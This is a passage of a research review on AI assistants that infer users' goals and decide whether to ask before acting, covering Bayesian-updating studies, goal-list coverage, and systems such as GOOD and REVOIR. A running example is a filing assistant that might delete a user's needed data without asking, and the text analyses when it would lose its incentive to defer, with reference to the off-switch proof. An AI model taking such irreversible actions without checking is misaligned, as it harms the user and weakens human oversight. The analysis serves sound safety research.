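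With only 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely and updates the probabilities after each choice. Its score is the best any assistant could expect to achieve.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updater | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
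| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the user's choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the exact updater's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B had only matched the score the exact updater had after one, and most of the other models barely improved. Asking the models to reason step by step or extending the conversation to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. In a later summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

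That assumption can make a model seem to have learned what its users want. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 real people, the untrained models did well from the beginning but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Many people do want cheap flights, so a model can please them without learning anything about them individually. Similarly, a filing assistant that assumed users want disk space would do well with most of them, but it would keep assuming this about the user who needs her raw data.

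Training helped a great deal. Gemma did better when it learned from the exact updater's guesses, many of them wrong, than when it learned from the users' true choices. Its accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training, from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products in an online shop. Qiu and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, so their results don't show how large the shortfall is in current models.

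With real people, the trained models outperformed the exact updater. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and the updater checks whether each set of preferences is compatible with the person's choice, so one careless choice can rule out their true preferences.

Checking whether an assistant recommends the right flight also only partly tests its beliefs about goals. In the file example, the incentive to defer comes entirely from a goal with a probability of 10%. An assistant could identify the most likely goal every time and still have no reason to ask, because it gave the other goals too little weight.

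*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines how confident Qiu and colleagues' models were. Both trained versions of Gemma put more probability on their chosen flight than the exact updater did, which in an assistance game would tend to lower Δ. The version trained on the updater's guesses tracked the updater's uncertainty better, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30 for the version trained on users' choices. Both disagreed with the updater most often when its probabilities didn't clearly favor one flight, which is when asking would be most useful.

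Tsvilodub and colleagues could also decode beliefs about the user from the internal activity of both trained versions. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers overwrote part of that activity with the pattern for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The version trained on the updater's guesses scored 77%. The other scored 52%, close to chance, so its recommendations didn't seem to depend on the decoded beliefs. An assistant might likewise contain a reasonable estimate of what a person wants but act on something else.

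### How large a contradiction would change the decision

Qiu and colleagues invented the users, so they could check their models' answers. Potash's items and the resolved forecasting questions also had known answers, but none of them were about what a person wanted. In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows the correct probabilities of a person's goals, and even her own account of her goals may conflict with what she does. Coherence tests still work there because they only compare a model's answers with each other.

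To see how much incoherence would matter, return to the file example. Let a be the chance of harm that the assistant uses to score deleting at once, and d the chance that it uses to score deferring. As long as deleting looks better than switching off,

Δ = 28.9a − 8.9d

If both are 10%, Δ is 2. Now suppose that d stays at 10% but the direct estimate, a, is lower. The assistant will stop asking at these points:

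| Penalty for asking | Value of a below which it deletes without asking | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 0.21 |

When asking is free, the gap has to be more than three times the mean residual of Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model in Potash's test. But individual residuals can be much larger than the mean. If the residuals were normally distributed with the spreads Potash reports, and if judgments of harm were similar to the judgments in that test, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash would wrongly refuse the free check two or three times in a hundred, and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never would.

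A penalty for asking leaves much less room for error. With a penalty of 1, a gap of 0.46 is enough, and Haiku and Gemini both had larger residuals on the hardest items. With a penalty of 1.5, Opus's average residual on those items would also be enough. These gaps matter only if the contradiction runs in the harmful direction.

Probabilities that agree with each other can still be wrong. In Potash's test, the models' average error against the truth ranged from 0.34 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.73 for Gemini, and every model's average error was larger than its average residual. Some of this error comes from how the models interpret words like "usually". If the filing assistant consistently underestimated a 10% chance of harm by those amounts, it would put the chance at about 7% or 5%, and Δ would fall from 2 to about 1.5 or 1.0. It would still accept a check that carried no penalty, but a smaller penalty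 would stop it from asking.

The researchers also supplied the possibilities in the tests of preferences and hidden causes. They told the flight assistants which four features could matter, and they told Potash's models that each source was either careful or careless. A scorer that did perfectly on both tests would still calculate a Δ of zero for deleting the files if the proposer had not listed reproducibility.

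## Tests of which goals a language model proposes

A scorer can only weigh the goals the proposer has written. Coverage is the chance that the list contains the person's true goal, or one equivalent to it for the decision at hand. In the file example, someone who needs the old files for a lawsuit and someone who needs them to reproduce results would both refuse the deletion. A list that mentions only reproducibility therefore still covers the lawsuit, as long as deleting the files would do about as much harm in both cases. The same list might not cover the lawsuit for the next decision, such as which files to send to a colleague.

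### The arithmetic of coverage

If each draw from the proposer independently produces the true goal with probability p, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.05, that probability is 77% for five draws and 8% for fifty. Reducing it to 5% takes 59 draws, or 299 if p is 0.01.

Draws from one model are rarely independent in this sense. Suppose the proposer writes the goal half the time in one conversation out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average is still 0.05 per draw, but five draws from the same conversation miss the goal about 90% of the time, and so do fifty. For a given average, variation between conversations makes such misses more common. A list written in a single call can do better than independent draws, because each entry depends on the earlier ones, so the model can avoid repeats.

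A proposer can also have high average coverage and still miss the goals that matter most for deference. If 70% of people want disk space, 20% want lower costs and 10% want reproducible results, a proposer that always lists disk space and lower costs has 90% coverage. But it omits reproducibility, the goal of everyone who would refuse the deletion, so Δ is zero for all users. A proposer that always lists disk space and reproducibility has only 80% coverage, but Δ is 2.5.

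### Guessing words from blocks

The experiment with lettered blocks by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shows how a short list of proposals goes wrong when the right answer is known. Participants watched a video of the blocks being stacked and guessed the answer, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. The video paused at several points so that they could add or remove guesses. Each of the 100 participants saw eight of the 16 scenarios. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants had never revised their guesses or had only added to them.

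The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words, and the exact model tracked all of them. The sampling model kept between 2 and 50 candidates, known as particles. After each move, it proposed new words that would complete the letters already stacked. It then weighted every candidate by how well that word explained the person's moves, assuming the person was stacking fairly efficiently, and dropped most of the poor ones. A third model made proposals without this check.

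The scenarios came in four kinds, which separate errors of proposing from errors of filtering:

- **Straightforward words.** Completing the visible letters was usually enough, and all the methods behaved similarly.
- **Guesses that later moves ruled out.** Someone puts "i" on top of "nk", which suggests "pink", but then puts "t" on top of the "p". That would be a wasted move for anyone spelling "pink". People and the sampling model were considerably more accurate here than the model that only made proposals.
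- **Misleading starts.** The first few moves suggested one word but were only preparation for another. In one scenario, both people and the two-particle model kept giving "atom" and "custom" a lot of weight. With more particles, the model tended to avoid this error because it proposed more new words at every step.
- **Uncommon words.** The answers included "aft", "wizard", "banish" and "chump". Most people didn't guess "chump" until the final move, because "jump" and "hump" seemed likelier, and the two-particle model largely missed it too. The exact model gave it a substantial probability two moves earlier.

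Participants' bonuses shrank as their lists grew, so some of them may have thought of "chump" and left it off.

Averaged over all the scenarios, a short list looks harmless. These are the results for the fastest version of each model that checks the moves, and for proposals alone:

| Method | Particles | Average probability given to the true word | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per move |
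|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All words | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| Propose and check | 2 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| Propose and check | 10 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| Propose and check | 50 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Propose only | 50 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 50 barely changes the average, but it cuts the variation between runs by more than three quarters. That variation matters because an assistant handles each conversation only once. Suppose one filing assistant gives the reproducibility goal a 10% probability in every run, while another gives it 20% in half its runs and leaves it out of the rest. Both have an average Δ of 2, but the second has no reason to ask in half of its conversations.

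Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a cruder proposer, which picked a stack of blocks more or less at random and completed it. The model using it gave the true word an average probability of 0.115 with two particles and about 0.16 with five or more. A longer list of proposals can therefore partly make up for their poor quality, if the assistant checks them against what the person does.

The proposer was an n-gram model, which predicts each letter from the few letters before it, so its miss rates are weak evidence of how often a large language model would leave out a goal. But the mechanism behind the "chump" error doesn't depend on the kind of model. Exact inference raises the probability of an unlikely word as soon as the evidence favours it, whereas a sampler has to draw the word first. The standard correction for a biased sample fixes the average over many runs, but it can't help in a run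 that never drew the right candidate. This limit applies to any proposer that lists only a few candidates and favours common ones.

A further result suggests that ordinary text is too narrow a guide to what people want. The model matched participants much better after the researchers flattened the word frequencies, so that rare words were less rare than in writing.

### How similar a language model's answers are

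Large language models tend to repeat themselves on open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They used an embedding model to convert the responses to vectors, which are close together when texts have similar content, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so asking several models for goals may add fewer new ones than expected.

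*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much sameness those scores represent, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Among responses from 43 of the original models, pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

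Counts of ideas are more useful for estimating coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, while a shadow appeared in only seven. At that rate, a set of 50 independent responses would include no shadow 63% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to the worst case among them.

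Some responses listed several metaphors instead of giving one. The responses contained 37 different metaphors in all, and 26 of them appeared only in these lists, never as a single answer. This is a reason to have a proposer write many goals in one call instead of asking it repeatedly for the most likely goal.

Asking for originality helped less clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant.

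Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. People also often compare time to a river, so the models' preference for that metaphor may accurately reflect human habits. However, a proposer has to list the less common human answers as well as the most common one.

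### Why training favours typical answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the repetition to the human ratings that developers use to train models. Among 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to rate the more typical text as more helpful. The researchers measured typicality as the probability that a base model, which has not had this training, assigns to the text.

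If this preference is the only difference between several equally good answers, training changes their probabilities to

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Since α is positive, γ is above 1, and common answers gain at the expense of rare ones. For example, suppose the base model would propose disk space, costs and reproducibility with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. With an invented γ of 2, these become 91%, 7% and 2%. Five independent draws would then miss reproducibility 91% of the time, compared with 59% for the base model.

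Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested one model, Tülu 3 70B, on a poetry task at successive stages of its training. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after training on example responses, then to 11% after training on preferences. The effect on proposed goals could differ in size, because typical answers may be especially dull in poetry.

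Their remedy is to ask the model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. When people rated the jokes' variety from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01. For stories, nearly all the gain came from adding the probabilities.

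### How much of the answer set a list contains

*Verbalized Sampling* tested coverage more directly, using 40 questions that each had at least 20 known valid answers, such as "Name a US state". It collected 100 responses per question in batches of 20 and measured the share of valid answers that appeared at least once. This share equals coverage as defined here only if the person is equally likely to have any of the valid answers in mind. Asking the model for probabilities increased the share without reducing accuracy.

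*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such advantage. On a set of simple questions, it compared a plain request for all the answers with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. GPT-4o's coverage was:

| Maximum number of answers | Plain request for all answers | Original prompt with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 48% | 44% |
| 50 | 90% | 69% |
| 100 | 93% | 78% |
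| 1,000 | 94% | 92% |

The length of the list made a bigger difference than the wording. Ten answers left out about half of what there was to find, and many goal-inferring assistants keep fewer than ten candidates. Fifty answers to the plain request included most of it, but raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 added barely one percentage point. The model may have stopped listing early or kept repeating itself. In either case, a higher limit alone wouldn't have added the missing answers.

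These questions are also easier than proposing goals. The US has 50 well-known states, and anyone can check which ones are missing, but there is no complete list of the reasons someone might want to keep a folder.

### Systems that propose mental states

Several systems use language models to suggest what someone might want or believe. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions about characters in stories and videos. A language model proposes a small set of possibilities for each unknown, such as a character's goal or belief. The system removes the unlikely ones, and the language model estimates the probabilities for a Bayesian calculation over the rest. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds another unknown or looks further back in the story.

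*AutoToM* reports 81% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 63% when GPT-4o, the model it runs on, answers directly. Without the removal step, the system used 53% more text and was about as accurate, at 80%. This is weak evidence that short lists are safe, because most of the benchmarks are multiple choice and the proposer reads the question before it suggests anything. The test has already supplied the right answer along with the wrong ones, so the accuracy shows how well the system chooses between possibilities but is little evidence of whether it would have thought of them.

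The rule for stopping could also favour incomplete lists. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. *AutoToM* accepts a result when its entropy plus a small penalty for complexity falls below 0.693, the entropy of an even split between two possibilities. In the file example, the full list of three goals has an entropy of 0.80, so *AutoToM* would keep looking. If reproducibility is left off the list, the entropy is 0.53 and it would accept the answer. Leaving out a goal makes the remaining probabilities look more certain, so a rule based on certainty can't detect the omission.

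*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes thought-tracing, a related method that keeps a weighted set of written hypotheses about a character's mental state and has a language model revise them after each event. When the hypotheses become too similar, the method paraphrases them. This varies the wording, but a paraphrase of "free disk space" is still the same goal, and duplicates can distort the weights.

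In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes the whole space of possible goals and beliefs as code, and a separate program does the inference. The tasks include inferring which food truck a student prefers and which gem a player is trying to reach. The system's ratings agreed with human ratings more closely than did those of several language models answering directly. However, the instructions and pictures largely determine the possible goals in these tasks. Ying and colleagues found that the model's working programs varied little in meaning, and used only one for each task.

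### Which goals are likely to be missing

A language model's list is still a large improvement over a hand-written one. The designers of a filing assistant might list goals for disk space, costs and backups, and nothing the person said could add a fourth. A language model that reads an email from a lawyer can propose that the person wants to keep the files as evidence. Even the models that keep returning to rivers can produce dozens of other metaphors. If a goal is common and the conversation contains some hint of it, a list of several dozen entries probably includes it.

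The remaining omissions are unlikely to be random, though. Training favours typical answers, so proposers will miss unusual goals more often than common ones, and longer lists or additional models may not help people with unusual goals much. Proposers also depend on cues. The n-gram model completed the letters it could see, and a language model works from what the person has said and done. It can use general knowledge to propose many constraints that nobody mentions, such as keeping the data that support a published paper, but it is less likely to propose one that is both unmentioned and unusual, such as a promise to a former colleague to keep her drafts.

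Some goals form only after the assistant writes its list. The person may have no view on the raw data until a journal asks for it next month. Coverage as defined above doesn't count this as a miss, since there is no true goal to find yet, but deleting the files would still harm her. A proposer could also list future needs, although there are even more of those than current ones.

None of the studies cited here measures how well a model covers goals that few people hold but that are harmful to miss, or counts how many valid readings of an ambiguous request a model lists. A suitable test would have people write down their constraints privately before talking to the assistant, and would report results separately for those who would refuse the proposed action. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses the constraints of fewer than 1% of these people would take about 300 of them without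 a single miss. If only one user in ten would refuse, the test would need about 3,000 conversations.

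## Experiments with assistants built this way

Two research groups have built complete assistants from a proposer and a scorer. These assistants talk with a user, decide when they know enough, and then shop, cook, write code or answer a question. Ma and colleagues call their method GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call theirs REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). Both groups measured helpfulness, mostly with simulated users, so their results are only indirect evidence about deference.

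### GOOD with role-play scoring

GOOD exists in two versions with different scorers and separate results. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* describes the earlier one. Its goal list starts with a single entry, "Unspecified", which stands for a person with no stated goal. Each round of conversation then has six steps:

1. The assistant asks a question and the person answers.
2. The scorer gives every entry on the list a probability.
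3. If "Unspecified" comes out on top, the proposer adds new goals.
4. A language-model call removes goals that look unlikely or unsafe. A goal also leaves the list if it has ranked last for more than a set number of rounds.
5. The scorer runs again on the revised list.
6. A planner acts on the few likeliest goals, or does nothing if "Unspecified" is still on top.

The assistant scores each goal by telling a language model to role-play someone who has that goal, then checking how probable the user's actual words would be in that role. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. For "Unspecified", the model role-plays someone without any goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", those words are more probable from someone without a goal than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the proposer looks for a new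 goal.

The paper calls the result a likelihood, but defines it as

P(u given g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, ĝ)

where u is what the person said, g is the goal, π is the language model's score and the sum runs over all the goals on the list. A true likelihood sums to one over everything that a person with goal g might say. This quantity sums to one over the goals, so it is really the posterior of an assistant that started with equal probabilities.

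The difference is harmless within a single update, because the divisor is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule. But dividing by it erases how surprising the person's words were. Suppose she says "keep those for the lawyers", and the model scores this at two in a billion for someone who wants disk space and one in a billion for someone who wants lower costs. The goals get 67% and 33%, just as they would after a remark that fitted both well. Including "unspecified" recovers some of the lost information. If its score is 100 in a billion, it gets 97% of the probability and the proposer runs.

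However, this only detects a poor fit. If the person has spent the week complaining about the crowded server, "free disk space" explains her words better than a role-play without a goal does, even if she also needs the files for a lawsuit. The probability of "unspecified" then stays low, so the assistant isn't prompted to look further.

Two other features of the algorithm could weaken deference. As printed, the update takes the transcript as input but not the earlier probabilities, so a revealing answer in round two need not affect the probabilities in round three. The rule for dropping goals that repeatedly rank last also ignores how probable they are. In the file example, the assistant drops the reproducibility goal if it keeps ranking last, even though its probability stays at 10%.

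The researchers tested the scorer alone on multiple-choice questions with five options. A language model reworded each option four times, and the 20 rewordings served as the goal list. The scorer then read the correct option in its original words and had to pick one of that option's rewordings from the list. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Scorer | Without "Unspecified" | With "Unspecified" |
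|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Recognising a sentence from a paraphrase is much easier than inferring a goal from a remark that only hints at it. The small drop in the last column shows that "Unspecified" is rarely chosen by mistake when the right goal is on the list. The test didn't include lists without the right goal, where "Unspecified" should be chosen.

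In the full experiments, a language model played the person. There were ten shoppers, with aims such as baking a gluten-free chocolate cake or stocking a café, and five household users, one of whom wanted her valuables moved into a safe. Raters saw the person's profile and the final cart or list of actions, but not the conversation. They compared GOOD with an assistant that kept no goal list and worked from the transcript, and with one that kept a list but simply asked a language model to pick the likeliest goal:

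| Task | Raters | GOOD against no goal list | GOOD against a list with simple prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Language model | Better | Better |
| Shopping | People (13 evaluations) | No significant difference | Better |
| Household | Language model | No significant difference | Better |
| Household | People (19 evaluations) | No significant difference | Better |

Human raters therefore saw no clear benefit from keeping a goal list. Judging by the last column, a poorly scored list may be worse than none. But with only one conversation per profile, differences between methods are hard to separate from luck.

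### GOOD with pairwise comparisons

The role-play scorer needs token probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. In the later version, Ma and colleagues instead have a language model compare pairs of goal sets and choose the likelier one. The winner gets two points for and the loser two points against. If the model calls them equally likely, each gets one point for, and if it calls them equally unlikely, each gets one against. Adding one to each total gives α and β, and the assistant considers a goal set certain enough to act on if

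α / (α + β) ≥ 0.85

and the variance of the corresponding Beta distribution, a standard model of uncertainty about a success rate, is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough. They make α 7 and β 1, for a mean of 0.875 and a variance of about 0.012.

A win rate measures how often a goal set beats its rivals, not how likely it is to be true. A goal set with a probability of 30% passes if it beats three rivals that have 23% or 24% each. A goal set also passes with six "equally likely" verdicts, so the assistant can be "certain" of several incompatible goals at once. Running more comparisons also reduces the variance without any new evidence from the person.

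The planner receives the uncertain goal sets, and its prompt suggests asking about them. This is better for deference than discarding them, but the method doesn't calculate how valuable an answer would be or how much harm a wrong action would do.

Ma and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on 30 questions. When the correct answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while direct prompting found it 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model wrote ten candidates, with no guarantee that the correct answer was among them, pairwise comparison scored 33%, no better than direct prompting at 27% to 34%. Answering without any list scored 37%, so some of the drop probably comes from questions the model couldn't answer by any method. The accuracy figures also don't separate cases where the list lacked the correct answer from cases where the list included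 it but the method ranked another answer first.

The main experiments used 35 simulated people who wanted groceries, household help, new code or bug fixes. Language models graded the results. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the assistants without a goal list. But the experiments tested seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each alternative, so GOOD had more chances to get the top score.

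Some of these simulated people have needs that could test whether an assistant protects against a rare but serious mistake. One shopper is allergic to nuts, another to dairy. The main results combine such failures into an overall score, so putting almonds in the first shopper's cart lowers the score somewhat.

The assistant also checks with the person before it ends the task, because an instruction in the planner's prompt allows it to finish only when she has confirmed that her preferences are met. The instruction may well be good design, but this apparent deference doesn't show whether uncertainty over goals gives the assistant a reason to check.

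### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from a conversational assistance game, in which the state consists of the outside world and the conversation so far. The user opens with a request to the assistant, and the two then take turns. On its turn, the assistant can ask a question or act. The reward depends on the final result and the user's hidden intent, and messages can incur a penalty. In one version the assistant's action ends the conversation, and in the other the user can accept or correct the action.

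One of the tasks is answering ambiguous questions. On each turn, the assistant goes through five steps:

1. The proposer lists five things the user might mean. Its prompt tells it to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy, which should reduce duplicates.
2. The scorer rates from 0 to 10 how consistent each intent is with what the user has said, and the assistant rescales the ratings to sum to one.
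3. The assistant drafts an answer and rates it against each intent. The weighted average of these ratings, less any charge for length, is the value of answering now.
4. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it role-plays a reply from a user with each intent, updates its beliefs, drafts a new answer and rates that.
5. It asks the best question if the expected result, less the charge for the words, is worth more than answering now.

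The question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has one answer for the 1947 film and another for the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the user means the older film, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering for the 1947 film immediately has an expected score of 0.6. Asking which film the user means scores 1 − c, where c is the penalty for the extra exchange, so the assistant asks if c is below 0.4.

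If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering at once becomes more attractive. The assistant estimates the chance of a correction as one minus its highest weight, here 0.4. If a correction carries a charge of k, answering is worth

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.4k

When corrections and questions are penalized equally, answering first is better than asking, because the user has to write again only if the answer was wrong. This makes sense for film trivia, but in the file example a correction after the deletion would come too late.

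The assistant's estimate of how likely the user is to correct it is also a weak point, because it is based on the assistant's own confidence. If the assistant's hypotheses leave out the user's real intent and it is sure of another one, it will expect her to be satisfied.

### When asking is never worse

The proof that asking is never worth less than acting at once assumes that the conditions of Good's theorem hold and that acting ends the conversation. Like the off-switch proof, it doesn't need the true goal to be on the list, so an assistant whose five listed intents are all wrong would still calculate that a free question can't hurt.

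One of Good's conditions is that the same actions are available before and after the question. This fails in practice because the assistant drafts new answers after each reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore prove a second result. Suppose the assistant drafts K answers and keeps the best, and each draft has a chance of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible reward. If rewards span a range of D, the assistant falls short of that best reward by, on average, at most

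ε + (D − ε) × δᴷ

Asking is guaranteed to be worthwhile if the reply is expected to raise the best possible reward by more than this amount. With invented values of D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the limit is 0.05 for five drafts but 0.34 for one, which is all the question-answering assistant writes. On the smallest model in the experiments, even seeing the correct answer in advance improved the score by only 0.12, so the guarantee would cover few of its questions.

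### Results on ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA is a set of ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and a reference answer for each meaning. One language model played the user and another call graded the final answers from 0 to 1. ReAct, the main comparison, is a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action and keeps no explicit list of goals. Two other methods kept the same kind of list as REVOIR. One valued questions by how much they would sharpen the assistant's beliefs, and the other asked until those beliefs passed a set level of certainty. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

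| Method | Score, answer is final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Asks until fairly certain | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| Values sharper beliefs | 0.526 | 2.0 | 0.560 | 3.6 |
| REVOIR | 0.537 | 1.9 | 0.564 | 2.2 |
| Sees the correct answer | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 | 0 |

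The figures for REVOIR and the method that values sharper beliefs are for the smallest word budget, which heavily penalizes long messages. REVOIR's main advantage on this model is getting similar scores with fewer interruptions. On Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, its final answers were also better than ReAct's.

The method that asks questions until it is fairly certain did poorly, even though researchers tuned its certainty threshold separately for each model and setting. The best thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, so the same apparent certainty seems to mean different things for different models. A designer therefore couldn't safely set one threshold for every assistant.

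Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the extra effort goes into writing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask. They ran REVOIR on GPT-5.4-mini with no extra reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant with an explicit goal list would also ask less with more effort.

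Without any clarification, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gave a long answer that covered several possible meanings, for example by listing every actor who had played Santa in a version of the film. These answers scored higher than all the interactive methods, partly because the grader didn't penalise length. An assistant that only supplies information can cover several intents this way, but one that manages files can't both delete a folder and keep it.

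### Users who do not pay attention

The language model that REVOIR uses to predict replies differs from the one that plays the user, so its model of the user is always somewhat wrong. To increase this error, the researchers had the user answer a fifth of the assistant's questions with unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess," which REVOIR's model of the user did not account for.

It still had the highest score on both Llama models when the answer was final. When the user could correct answers, it had the highest score on the 70B model. On the 8B model, it scored within 0.004 of the method that values sharper beliefs while asking about half as many questions. The pattern held on the 8B model when the researchers raised the share of dismissive replies up to 90%, while the ReAct agents' answers became noticeably worse.

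This is encouraging, but a dismissive reply only withholds information. Misleading answers, such as a needless refusal, are the errors that remove the incentive to defer, and the simulated user didn't deliberately give any. "Just go with your best guess" also permits the assistant to act, so continuing after that reply differs from continuing after "stop".

### Breakfast with hidden preferences

ADAPT is a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects, where an assistant makes breakfast for someone whose preferences it can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking, while other methods could also ask along the way. The results with Llama 3.1 70B were:

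| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

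REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned method, with about a fifth as many questions. In the "with examples" row, however, its prompts contained the complete preferences of the familiar people, so they already included the right profile when it cooked for one of them. A standard assistance game similarly supplies a list that contains the true goal. The results for new people are a fairer test of open-ended inference, and REVOIR still did well with them.

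The researchers also varied how the assistant stored and updated its beliefs. It tracked either six complete profiles or 16 separate yes-or-no preferences, such as "avoids dairy". Each turn, it either rated everything again from scratch or added the evidence from the latest reply to its existing weights. For new people, the results were:

| What the assistant tracks | How it updates | Without examples | With examples |
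|---|---|---|---|
| Six whole profiles | From scratch | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Six whole profiles | Adds new evidence | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Sixteen separate preferences | From scratch | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| Sixteen separate preferences | Adds new evidence | 49.5% | 56.0% |

Adding new evidence made little difference, even though it is closer to Bayes' rule. Tracking preferences separately improved the results by 6 to 17 points, although several of these averages varied by 7 or 8 points between groups of people. So what the assistant could represent seems to have mattered more for helpfulness than how it updated.

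Listing preferences separately may also be better for deference. Sixteen yes-or-no items can describe 65,536 kinds of people, compared with six for a set of six profiles. A rare constraint can also have its own probability without being part of a profile. In the file example, "needs reproducible results" could stay at 10% while "wants disk space" is at 90%, and the person could want both. But a language model still writes the 16 items and is prompted to refine those with a very low probability, so a rare constraint may not stay on the list.

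How the assistant turns ratings into probabilities could also affect deference. The question-answering assistant divides each rating by the sum of the ratings. The kitchen assistant with whole profiles uses a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its rating. Suppose the scorer gives disk space a 10, lower costs an 8 and reproducibility a 5, which in the prompt means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts the goal. Dividing by the sum gives reproducibility 22% and makes Δ 4.3. A softmax on the same raw ratings gives it 0.6% and makes Δ 0.12, so the assistant would skip the question if asking carried even a small penalty.

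### Assistants without a proposed list

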